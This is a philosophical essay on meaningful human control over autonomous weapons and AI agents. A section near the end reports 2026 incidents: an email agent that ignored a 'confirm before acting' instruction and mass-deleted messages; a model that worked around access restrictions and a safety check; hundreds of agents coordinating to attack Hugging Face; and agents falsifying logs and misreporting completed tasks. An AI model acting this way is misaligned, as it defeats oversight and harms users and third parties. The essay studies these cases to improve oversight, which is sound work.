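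Finally, people can set the targeting parameters, which are the conditions an object must meet before the weapon attacks it. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. Its users could require a match from all three sensors, raise the confidence level needed for an attack, or load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never strike. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, they might switch off the vibration sensor so that the weapon does not miss its targets. Where there are many kinds of heavy vehicle, they might add a camera and also require a visual match.

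Wood takes his main distinction from Sean Welsh's article in The Conversation, *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. Welsh distinguishes the firing loop, in which a weapon selects and engages targets, from the earlier policy loop, which produces the rules for doing so. His example is Patriot, an air-defence system that selects targets according to rules its programmers have entered. People could also be out of the policy loop if a machine developed its own targeting rules by unsupervised learning.

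Wood argues that meaningful human control depends on the policy loop. The people who release a weapon control it, even though they are off the firing loop, if they can reasonably foresee what it will do and know how to narrow the possibilities. He stresses that they must be competent, since writing the rules is not enough. People had written Patriot's rules, but it still attacked friendly forces. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite those attacks as a tragic result of people trusting automation too much.

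### Tanks and bulldozers

The anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Wood suggests keeping it away from construction sites and farmland, or using it at night, when tanks may be out but farmers are not. Some invented numbers show how much this could help.

Suppose the weapon searches 20 square kilometres an hour, attacks 80 per cent of the bulldozers it finds and carries enough missiles not to run out. In a district of 1,000 square kilometres, 50 bulldozers work by day, nearly all on construction sites. A 200-square-kilometre part of the district has no construction sites. On average, one bulldozer works there by day, and one works there at night only one night in ten. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the area searched per hour, times the number of working bulldozers per square kilometre, times 0.8, times the number of hours.

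| Mission (invented figures) | Working bulldozers per km² | Hours | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, by day | 0.05 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Part without construction sites, by day | 0.005 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Same part, 3 a.m. to 5 a.m. | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.016 |
| Same part, 3 a.m. to 11 a.m., with work starting at 6 a.m. | 0.0005, then 0.005 | 8 | 0.424 |

Excluding the construction sites and waiting until night reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks per mission from 1.6 to 0.016, or about one in every 60 missions, even though the weapon is no better at recognising bulldozers. A smaller area helps here only because it leaves out the places with the most bulldozers. If the bulldozers were spread evenly, halving the area would make no difference to a two-hour mission, because the weapon would search as much ground and find as many bulldozers.

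Longer missions are riskier for two reasons. Eight hours of darkness would raise the expected number to 0.064, four times the figure for two hours, because the weapon searches more ground. But an eight-hour mission that starts at 3 a.m. continues into the working day, which raises the number to 0.424, more than 26 times the figure for the two-hour mission. A planner who considered only the launch time would miss most of this risk.

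Whether one wrongful attack in 60 missions is acceptable depends on what the missions achieve. Wood treats this as a separate question from control. He says a soldier who releases the weapon knowing that it may hit a bulldozer still has meaningful control over it. By that standard, a commander who knew the figures could control the weapon in all four missions, including the first, which she probably should not order. This is a weaker sense of control than that of Article 36, which wanted control to protect people from wrongful attacks. On Wood's account, that protection also depends on the commander respecting the law.

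### Extending the will or offloading it

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and releases a weapon that can do so. Each attack on an armoured vehicle then follows from his decision, although he did not pick out the vehicles one by one. Wood compares him to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from. The thrower knows civilians might be inside and cannot control where each fragment goes, but he has decided to accept that risk.

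A "will-offloading" system leads people to let it decide for them. Wood's main example is decision-support software that sorts through intelligence and recommends targets. The software cannot fire anything, and a person may have to approve every strike. But the recommendation comes first and influences how that person thinks about the target. People also often trust such software more than their own judgment. Wood says that people who simply defer to it are "not meaningfully controlling anything".

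A decision-support tool with a human approving every strike may therefore leave people with less control than an autonomous weapon with no operator. The weapon's user has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, because she cannot correct it later. Wood considers the objection that officers set parameters for decision-support software too. He replies that the weapon's user decides before the machine acts, while the software's user becomes involved only after the machine makes a recommendation.

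This reply compares a careful commander with a careless analyst. A commander in a hurry might accept a search area and target profile suggested by her planning software, and so offload her will before the launch. A careful analyst could check each recommendation against information that was not available when the officers set the parameters. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether decision-support software leads people to offload their will, and he describes his distinction as only a first look. "Will-extending" and "will-offloading" seem to describe ways of using a system better than kinds of system. His example still shows that human approval at the end of a process does not prove that a human made the decision.

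### What can go wrong after release

Limits set in advance depend on a forecast of what the weapon will meet. According to Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, commanders and operators need to know the weapon and its surroundings before they can choose a suitable weapon and restrict where it operates, and only then can they predict what it will do. A mistake about the surroundings therefore affects every later step. In the bulldozer example, planners who did not know about a construction site could not exclude it.

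A forecast that is right at launch can also be wrong an hour later. If a flood brought out repair crews, and as many bulldozers worked at night as by day, the expected number of wrongful attacks in the two-hour night mission would be 0.16, ten times the forecast. Someone might learn about the flood but have no way to send that information to the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the state still owes civilians a duty of care at this point, but its agents can no longer do anything to fulfil it. They also cite the ICRC's view that control at the planning stage does not adequately reflect what the law requires. Even for targets chosen in advance, they would normally have a person confirm that nothing important has changed.

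Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight, and that people can control only their actions and the processes they start, not every outcome. This is true, but far less is likely to change in the second or so before a bullet lands than in a night of searching. He accepts that people must take more precautions as the distance and the delay increase, though he sets no limit on either. His account would be stronger with a rule that a mission must end before its forecast becomes unreliable. If a planner could forecast the bulldozers only until 6 a.m., the mission would have to end by then.

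Better technology may not make a weapon's behavior easier to predict. Roorda describes a paradox in which a more sophisticated weapon could operate in more complex places, but commanders may restrict it more because they do not understand how it will respond.

Wood also assumes that states and companies act in good faith and at least try to obey the law, because he thinks no rule would matter to those who don't. These assumptions limit what his argument shows, since many commanders are neither fully careful nor lawless. An honest commander under pressure may be too optimistic about a forecast, or extend a mission by an hour because the weapon has not found anything. Rules about control have to work for her as well. The direct requirement faces a similar problem, because an honest operator may approve attacks without much thought.

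Wood also excludes systems that learn in the field, because people might then no longer control the program they had released. This restriction has some support among diplomats. In an April 2026 summary quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), the chair of the UN expert group asks states to ensure that weapons cannot significantly modify their own mission parameters. Like Wood, the chair also asks for a defined perimeter and for effects that people can anticipate. But the chair adds timely deactivation, which for a weapon off the loop would require something like a timer.

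Even if a system cannot learn in the field, people may not understand what it learned earlier. The husky classifier had finished learning before anyone used it, and it still responded to snow. A weapon with a similar flaw could stay within its permitted area and hours and follow its programmed rules exactly, but still attack the wrong things. Its users would have to find the flaw through testing before they could set limits to account for it.

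### Mines and artillery

Wood argues that control need not continue until impact. If it had to, he says, anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that need no guidance after launch would all be inherently wrong to use, and they clearly are not. These examples refute the view that every weapon must stay under someone's command until it strikes. How far they support releasing an autonomous weapon for several hours depends on what the users of those weapons have fixed beforehand.

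An artillery crew usually fixes both the place and the time of the explosion, because the shell lands soon after firing, where the crew aimed it. Someone who lays a mine fixes the place but not the time, so she may not know who will be nearby when it explodes. A commander who releases a loitering munition limits the place and the time but does not fix either exactly. Ordinary artillery is therefore a weaker precedent for her control than Wood suggests. Artillery shells with sensors are a closer comparison because they also select a target within an area, though they search only briefly.

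Mines are partial evidence against Wood's account. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, even though someone chose where to put them, so the states that joined it did not consider control over place sufficient. But the treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, which respond to a narrower class of targets, and this fits Wood's emphasis on targeting parameters. The 1907 rule on drifting sea mines also fits his account, because it made a weapon acceptable by limiting how long it remained dangerous. These examples suggest that limits set in advance can be enough if they are tight, and that setting no time limit is especially dangerous.

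### Developers, commanders and operators

Wood focuses on the people who release a weapon. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, also considers those who build it and those who supervise it. Her article for West Point's Modern War Institute starts with an imagined near-future attack. An AI-enabled Reaper finds enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. It prompts the operator to approve a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking, and the drone attacks without an answer, killing six noncombatants.

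Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control. A planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, and developers had designed its behaviour. Someone must also have arranged for it to attack if the operator did not answer. That person had more influence over the deaths than an operator with three seconds left. If the drone had needed approval before firing, the operator's hesitation would have prevented the attack.

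In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco divides the work among three groups:

- **Developers** choose the training data, the learning method and the operator's display. Unrepresentative data may cause a weapon to misidentify targets systematically, so she wants lawyers involved from the beginning.
- **Commanders** decide whether to use the weapon, and limit its area, targets and hours. They also oversee training, maintenance and software updates.
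- **Operators** guide the weapon by authorising adjustments, observe what it does and stop it if necessary.

She thinks operators may have the least control of the three, because they can become overloaded or inattentive and the machine may act too fast for them. But she keeps them involved, since commanders cannot foresee every change and testing cannot cover everything, especially against an enemy who adapts. Operators can then make late corrections, which is not possible with Wood's weapon off the loop. The groups also affect one another's work. The Modern War Institute article points out that an operator may respond differently to a 95 per cent chance that a target is hostile than to a 5 per cent chance that it is not, so the developer who chooses the display may influence the operator's decision.

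Trabucco does not claim that the three stages together amount to meaningful human control, and she is right not to. Developers might assume that commanders will keep the weapon away from towns, while commanders assume that operators will stop it if it approaches one, and operators assume that developers have trained it to recognise houses. All three groups would have exercised judgement, but none would have prevented an attack on a town. Trabucco asks armed forces to specify who makes each judgement, when and where. In this case, someone would have to be responsible for keeping the weapon out of towns and for checking that the limits set by the others were enough to do so.

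## Setting terms in advance for AI agents

The users of an autonomous weapon like Wood's can think through most of what it might do, because it flies one mission and makes a few attacks. An AI agent that handles someone's correspondence may take hundreds of small steps a day, in situations its user cannot list beforehand. Baum and colleagues argue that people can still set terms for such an agent in advance, as long as they keep revising them based on what it does. They call this anticipatory oversight.

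The agent in their example answers a research-group leader's mail and accepts or declines meetings for her. Under the strict form of the direct requirement, she would have to approve every item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours and she needs 20 seconds to judge each one. She would get a request every 90 seconds and spend about an hour and three quarters of her day on approvals. That may be quicker than writing the replies herself, but she could do little else between requests.

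She could instead let the agent run and review the totals. Suppose 10 students and a group of 20 collaborators and journalists ask for meetings one week. The agent declines a request when the slot is already taken, and students tend to ask at short notice, after the others have booked. It declines 8 of the students and 4 of the others. The weekly report shows 12 refusals out of 30 requests, which looks normal for a busy person. If she thinks to break the figure down by group, she learns on Friday that eight students have gone without supervision.

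Having her approve each refusal might not have helped. Each was defensible, so she would have seen that the slot was taken and agreed, but the harm came from the refusals taken together. Baum and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has good reason to see it, then to another. After half a dozen such decisions, the confidential work has spread far more widely than she would have allowed.

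### Before and after the run

Baum and colleagues argue that automation weakens two of Sheridan's five supervisory jobs, monitoring and intervening, which people do while the system is running. The more an agent does by itself, the less anyone can monitor it without slowing it to human speed, and people who watch for rare faults lose concentration. Most of the useful supervision therefore moves to planning and teaching before the run and learning after it.

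Managers already delegate in this way. In Peter Drucker's classic account, a manager sets goals and limits for a subordinate, leaves her to do the work and assesses the result. But this relies on an unwritten understanding that people in an organisation share. An assistant who had worked in the research group for a year would know that a doctoral student in trouble comes before a journalist, and the group leader could ask her whether she saw why. A language model may have learned something similar in training, but the group leader has to spell out her reasons because she cannot count on that, and a conversation with the agent may not correct a misunderstanding.

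### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda, an explicit and documented statement of the conditions under which someone delegates work to an agent. It has four kinds of content, illustrated here for the group leader:

- **Purposes** are what the agent should pursue, and what comes first when aims conflict. It should keep her diary workable, but supervision has priority over interviews.
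- **Authorisation boundaries** are the actions, tools, data and people that are in or out of scope. It may decline meetings, but it may not send manuscripts outside the group.
- **Considerations** are the broader, more distal reasons that the agent should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as her duty to make time for students.
- **Escalation triggers** are the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or a worrying pattern.

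A trigger could have caught the problem with the students. If the agenda had required the agent to consult her after the third refusal to a student in one week, she could have decided the other five cases herself. But the example is useful because she had not thought of counting students separately, which she would have needed to do to set that trigger.

The considerations are included because fixed rules cannot cover every case. Suppose the group leader lets the agent decline unsolicited requests from the media, and a long-standing collaborator then writes to her, this time as a journalist. She could add an exception for him, but other cases would soon need their own. An agent given the reason for the rule, which is to protect her time from strangers, might recognise that the reason does not apply to him.

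It is uncertain whether agents can do this reliably. Baum and colleagues cite experiments by Kilov and others in which language models handled neatly packaged moral problems well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from a mass of other detail, which is much closer to what an agent must do with a real inbox.

The group leader does not have to write all the terms from scratch, because many come with her roles, as the four authors argue in their reply to Veluwenkamp. They ask for an agenda that she can inspect and correct, even if it is incomplete.

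### Holding the agent to its terms

A written agenda cannot control an agent by itself, so Baum and colleagues describe three ways to bind the agent to it. Alignment trains the agent to respond to the agenda's reasons. Internal containment builds limits into the agent's decision process, for example by blocking certain tools regardless of the agent's inclinations. External containment consists of restricted network access, monitors that can halt the agent, and procedures for handing over to a person. The three work together, so a boundary can still hold if the training behind it fails.

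The group leader then specifies, runs and inspects the agenda in a repeating cycle. She writes the terms, perhaps tries them out in a simulation, and has the agent work under them. Afterwards she reads what it did, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes. She may discover a commitment she had never put into words, such as her priority for students, or a conflict she had left the agent to settle. Other people may object too, including a student who could not get a meeting. She revises the agenda and the agent runs again.

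For this to work, the software has to let her state reasons as well as rules, keep records she can compare with the agenda, and quickly pass her revisions to the agent. A log with a million entries would be inadequate, even if accurate, because no one could read it.

The cycle also works only for mistakes that people can tolerate once. The group leader can apologise to the students and see them next week, but she cannot make a manuscript confidential again once a rival has read it. Inspection comes too late for irreversible actions, which need a firm boundary from the start or a trigger that brings in a person before the agent acts.

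### When the operator comes back

Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention during the run. The escalation triggers connect the two. The agent works alone most of the time, but when a trigger fires, the group leader enters a direct operational relationship with it, on conditions she set beforehand.

Someone who holds that a person must approve every act will not accept this account, because nobody approves the acts that set off no trigger. The account is less objectionable to someone who asks only for a power to stop the agent, since it leaves that power in place. For both, the difficulty is that a trigger might not fire when it should. If the agent judges its own uncertainty, the group leader hears only about the doubts it recognises. The account therefore assigns triggers mainly to external containment, where a separate monitor can fire them. She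 still depends on a machine to alert her, but that machine need not be the agent she is checking.

### Four ways to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure by the stage at which each occurs and who must answer for it. The table illustrates these types with examples about the neglected students.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits or misstates something important | The group leader never mentions that students have priority | The group leader |
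| Translation | The software does not put the agenda into a form the agent can use | "Make time for students" becomes a rule to keep one free hour a week | The software's provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not keep to the agenda while running | The agent has the right terms but declines the students anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly checks what the agent did against the agenda | The group leader skips the log, or the log is unreadable | The group leader, or the provider if the log is at fault |

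All four failures leave the students without supervision, so the outcome alone does not show which one occurred. To find out, someone has to compare what the group leader wrote, what the agent received and what it did. The remedy depends on which failure it was, because a longer agenda will not help if the agent ignores the one it has.

### Luck and the appearance of control

Two group leaders might write equally careful agendas, yet only one leader's agent might meet a case that neither leader foresaw. If we judge the leaders differently, our judgement depends partly on chance, which philosophers call moral luck. Baum and colleagues accept that their account shifts this luck but doesn't remove it. Whether the agent happens to act well in a given case matters less, but it matters whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that came up.

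They reply that bad luck need not count as fault. On their view, the unlucky group leader must answer for the harm even if she did nothing wrong, but she can excuse herself by showing that she could not reasonably have foreseen the case. This protects her from unfair blame. Luck still makes some difference, because the other group leader was no more careful but never has to explain anything.

Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that agendas, logs and revision records might create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce all the documents, satisfy its auditors and leave the agent to behave as before. They concede that their account does not prevent this, but argue that it makes the illusion easier to recognise, because an agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a checklist, and looking for patterns in the agent's conduct is different from filing records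 of it. They add that the person in charge remains answerable however complete the paperwork is.

Their definition of tracking suggests a more direct test, changing the agenda to see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. If the group leader moves supervision to the top of her priorities and the agent keeps declining students at the same rate, her agenda has no effect on its decisions. The test would reveal terms that an agent ignores, but not considerations that nobody had included.

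### Instructions that did not last

Several incidents in 2026 tested whether agents keep to terms that people set in advance. The one closest to the secretary agent happened in February to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. She had told an OpenClaw agent with access to her email to "confirm before acting", but it deleted messages without asking. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, puts the number in the hundreds. Willison (2026) reproduces her account, in which she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the agent lost her instruction when it condensed the record of a long session to save space.

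This looks like a compliance failure, since the agent had the term and stopped following it. It could also be a translation failure, because the software stored the instruction in a form it could later discard. Either way, the term that failed was a demand for direct control, since Yue had asked to approve each action. That requirement was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing outside the agent blocked a deletion she had not confirmed.

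She was also supervising the agent live and told it to stop, but it carried on until she reached the computer and shut the program down. A working stop button on her phone would have saved many of the messages. The case therefore supports keeping a power to intervene that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes similar trouble with a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff gave the model a benchmark task and told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions asked entrants to submit results on the public website GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent about an hour getting past a restriction on outside access to do so. OpenAI closed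 the submission quickly, but other people had already seen it and used its ideas.

The agent broke a clear term and its containment failed, so this too was a compliance failure. An agent should consult a person when its instructions conflict, as the two sets did here. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers and gone back to the user. This lack of persistence made an explicit escalation rule unnecessary, but it disappeared as the models improved. A live supervisor could well have helped, because an hour is long enough to notice what the agent is trying to do.

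In another case, the same model tried to obtain other entrants' private solutions. When an automatic check blocked it, the model got around the check through steps that could each look acceptable. The secretary agent's refusals could also each look acceptable, but they added up to harm by accident, whereas the model took these steps to defeat a safeguard. This aim was explicit in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning, so anyone reading either would have understood it, but a check on single actions did not detect it.

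OpenAI paused access to the model. It then trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether it continues. This is close to the conditional supervision that Baum and colleagues propose. In OpenAI's own tests, which replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company itself rated those they missed as low severity.

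### The Hugging Face incident

On the day it published that post, OpenAI found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, each working on its own task. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

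People had noticed warning signs much earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led on-call staff to similar activity in a run of the same test, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled a shared service. Security staff repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI was alerted to its agents' activity only on 19 July and linked it to the break-in a day later.

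The incident shows three of the four failures. Compliance failed most plainly, since neither the agents' training nor the barriers around them kept them to their terms. Redwood Research and METR report that the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Most of the agents active on the board at the time joined in anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

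The agents' instructions also failed to specify what to do when they could not solve a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI writes that the agents faced difficult tasks "without a safe exit", and it is now training models to report a broken task or stop. An agenda with a suitable escalation trigger would have included that instruction from the beginning, though agents that ignored other limits might have ignored this one too.

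Inspection failed because people did little in response to what they saw. In the cycle that Baum and colleagues describe, people must learn from one run before they start the next. Here, the tests resumed two days after staff took the damaged service offline, when the leaders responsible for the response did not yet know that the message board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

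To prevent the attack, a live supervisor would have needed a monitor to select what to read. Someone reading a single agent's reasoning could have seen that it had left its task, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and nobody could have read them all. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, and the METR inquiry did not examine the safeguards, but the claim is plausible because the agents' reasoning was so explicit.

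On 27 June, people had both the information and the power to stop a run, but they let it continue. Stopping it might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs, unless they had also worked out what the agents were doing. They had no adequate rule for responding to what they saw. Under a new rule described by OpenAI, responders to a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. These terms, set in advance for the supervisors, make stopping the default when people are unsure.

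Anticipatory oversight also does not yet cover everything that happened in the incident. Baum and colleagues limit their account of responsibility to one person supervising agents, leaving aside negotiation between agents and supervision by institutions. At Hugging Face, the agents influenced each other's conduct. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped to question whether an action was allowed, then went ahead when another agent gave permission. An agenda for such agents has to specify whose permission counts, and the software has to enforce that rule.

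Inspection is harder on this scale too. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 mostly very long records of agents' work. They had to rely on AI agents to read the records, and say these agents were often unreliable. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, although the falsifications that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two statements may concern different records, but anyone inspecting an agent's work needs to know whether they have the kind that agents falsified. The Decoder reports that METR has said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, far longer than the pause between OpenAI's tests in July.

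In earlier tests, some deployed agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. Baum and colleagues had already concluded from these tests that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and current systems cannot support it, people should postpone using those agents rather than settle for weaker oversight. After the attack, OpenAI similarly stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. A smaller step may be enough for an email agent. Yue's agent could have sorted her inbox without permission to delete anything.

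## Whether control needs the power to intervene

When Summer Yue's agent began deleting her email, it was doing something she had good reason not to want, and she could not stop it from her phone. Everyone would agree that she had lost control. Cases with only one of these problems are harder. A commander who cannot recall her munition lacks control over it, however well it behaves, if control is the power to change what a system does. But she may still have control if it is instead a fit between what the system does and what people have reason to want.

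### The learner and the instructor

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish guidance control from regulative control. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) explains the difference with the example of a driver who turns right. In a normal car, she has guidance control because she guides the car, and regulative control because she has the power to guide it elsewhere. Now suppose the steering has a fault she doesn't know about. It works normally when she steers right, but if she tried to go any other way, the car would still veer right. She turns right exactly as before, so she keeps guidance control but has no regulative control.

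Fischer imagines a learner driving a car with two sets of controls. She steers right and the instructor does nothing, but if she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, he would have taken over and made the car go right. In Fischer's terms, she controls the car without having control over it. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, draws the same contrast for behaviour in general. He defines regulative control as the kind that entails genuinely accessible alternatives, and argues that responsibility requires only guidance control, the kind the learner has.

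Guidance control depends only on how the learner actually came to turn right, so Fischer ignores what the instructor would have done.

When a person supervises an AI system, however, she is in the instructor's seat and the machine steers. The example shows only that a driver can control a car without being able to make it go anywhere else, which leaves open whether a person can control a car that something else is driving.

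### Acting through a machine

Fischer also gives a two-stage account of how people control the consequences of their actions. The way the person comes to move her body must respond to reasons, as before. The process that leads from her movement to the result must also be sensitive to the movement, meaning that the result would not have occurred if she had moved differently and nothing else had intervened to cause it.

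Fischer's test can be applied to the commander. She launched the munition for reasons, and would have held back if she had seen a strong enough reason to. If she hadn't launched it, it would not have hit the truck. She therefore seems to have had guidance control over the destruction of the truck, although she could not have prevented it after launch.

This test is too easy to pass. Even a munition that chose its targets at random would pass, because it would have hit nothing if she had not launched it. Fischer's second stage requires the result to depend on what she did, but does not require anything after the launch to respond to reasons. That matters little for a thrown stone, since nothing is left to decide once it leaves the hand, but the munition still has to select a target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven solve this problem by treating the machine as part of the mechanism that must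 respond to reasons. Fischer's distinction shows that being unable to intervene does not by itself remove control, but they need the tracking condition to explain why the munition's behavior after launch should count as under anyone's control.

Fischer's work on omissions, however, suggests that people whose job is to watch need the power to intervene in order to have control. In one of his examples, John sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks that John may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. In Fischer's view, John lacks guidance control over that failure because the child would have drowned whatever he did.

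Suppose a supervisor sees an AI agent deleting files and decides to let it continue, unaware that the stop button is disconnected. By the same reasoning, she does not control whether the deletions continue, since pressing the button would have changed nothing. It would be different if the button worked but a hypnotist stood ready to prevent her from deciding to press it. Fischer discusses a similar case, devised by Alison McIntyre, in which a forest ranger decides not to fight a fire. If the ranger had seriously considered fighting it, a neurologist would have changed his mind, but if the ranger had decided to fight it and tried, he would have succeeded. McIntyre holds the ranger responsible for failing to stop the fire, and Fischer wants his own theory to allow for this.

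Guidance control therefore depends on what a person contributes. The commander contributes by launching the munition, and may have guidance control without being able to recall it. The supervisor contributes only by letting the agent continue, so she needs a working stop button to have guidance control. The direct requirement therefore correctly applies to her, even under the theory of control that its critics prefer.

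### A thermostat that knows no moral reasons

Wood argues that people can control a system that tracks no moral reasons at all. He sets the thermostat in his office to 72°F (22°C), and it switches the heating and air-conditioning on and off to keep the room at that temperature. He says this gives him guidance control over both the thermostat and the temperature. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot detect that reason.

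Because a thermostat might seem too simple to compare with an autonomous weapon, Wood imagines one that senses how warm he feels and learns to keep him comfortable, in ways he cannot easily follow. On the day of the meeting he is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. He adds that he might be able to change the setting only early in the morning. He thinks the thermostat would still be under meaningful human control, and that he would be at fault for forgetting his colleague.

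Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they require the behaviour of the people and the device together to vary with human reasons. The thermostat cannot detect the colleague's health, but its owner knows about it and can turn the dial. His forgetfulness need not count against him, since even a weak-willed person can meet Fischer's standard of moderate responsiveness.

The reply is weaker if the owner can adjust the thermostat only in the morning. If the colleague phones at noon to mention his condition, neither the owner nor the thermostat can then adjust the temperature for him. Together they respond only to what the owner knew that morning, just as the commander and her munition respond only to what she knew at launch.

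Another reply follows from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conclusion about weapons, although they do not apply it to thermostats. They hold that a weapon that cannot follow the law of war may still track the reasons of a commander who intends to break that law. By that standard, the thermostat tracks its owner's wish to be comfortable. They also say that the reasons that matter depend on the context, and that a self-driving car may be under control even though it cannot comply with the law of war. Similarly, an office thermostat may not need to respond to illness.

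Veluwenkamp cannot give this reply, because he thinks a system must track the reasons people really have, whether or not they act on them. On his reading, Wood's thermostat fails the tracking condition on the day of the meeting. Since it seems clear that Wood still controls the thermostat, the example is a good objection to the claim that control requires such strict tracking. Control could still require some responsiveness, since nobody would say that Wood controlled the temperature if the thermostat kept the room at 60°F wherever he set the dial.

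### An obedient machine that nobody can stop

Tracking may not be enough for control. Suppose engineers build sluice gates above a valley town and seal the computer that runs them in a vault. The gates store water for the farmers and release it in time to prevent floods. They always do what the townspeople have reason to want, but nobody can reprogram them, override them or switch them off. It seems wrong to say that the townspeople control the gates, just as the subjects of a wise king don't control him even if he always governs as they would wish.

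One reply is that the gates may not track anything, because they might behave the same way if the relevant reasons changed. Suppose the engineers wrote a fixed timetable that happens to suit the town. If the town then built a hospital on the low ground, the gates would still follow the timetable and flood it, just as the stuck detector always reports an empty street.

But if the gates do respond to change, it matters whether they respond to what the townspeople decide or to what the townspeople have reason to want. If the town votes to keep the reservoir lower and the gates then keep it lower, the townspeople can change what the gates do even though they cannot open the vault. That is a power over the gates, so it is no longer odd to say that the townspeople control them. If the gates respond only to what is good for the town, a foolish vote will have no effect. The townspeople then have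 no power over the gates, even though the gates do what people have reason to want.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss a case like this, but they explain why tracking does not amount to power. When they describe how a mechanism would behave in other circumstances, they mean only that it has a certain disposition, not that the person could bring those circumstances about. So the gates can have the right disposition even if no one is able to use it.

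The gates and the thermostat are therefore both problems for the view that tracking means responding to the reasons people really have. The thermostat suggests that this kind of tracking is not necessary for control, and the gates suggest that it is not sufficient. A system that meets this standard behaves well, but it may not be under anyone's control. If tracking instead means responding to what people have decided, it comes closer to control, but the system will also carry out their bad decisions.

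Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can also reply that they never claimed tracking was sufficient, since a system must meet the tracing condition too. If every engineer who understood the gates has died, the gates fail that condition. But suppose one surviving engineer understands the gates perfectly and accepts that people may blame her for what the gates do, but can't change anything either. She meets the tracing condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it. Yet they also write that tracing ensures there are people "capable and motivated" to prevent unwanted outcomes, and she is no longer capable of that.

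She was capable of it before her colleagues sealed the vault, when she could have tested the gates, changed the program or refused to install them. If that earlier capability counts, this relaxed account also requires a power to affect what the system does, but someone may use that power years before the system acts. If it doesn't count, the account requires some continuing power to intervene and comes close to the direct requirement.

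The example of the learner driver does not show that the gates are controlled. She could not have turned left because of her instructor, but he did nothing, and Fischer could leave him out because the learner was steering. The seal on the vault is different, because even without it the townspeople would not be doing anything to guide the gates.

### Firing blind

Wood gives another example against setting the standard for control too high. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has no meaningful control over exactly where each bullet lands. But Wood says the shooter clearly has meaningful control over the gun, and is using it in a negligent, dangerous and criminal way. If uncertainty about where bullets land removed that control, soldiers would also lose control of their weapons whenever a gust of wind made their shots uncertain.

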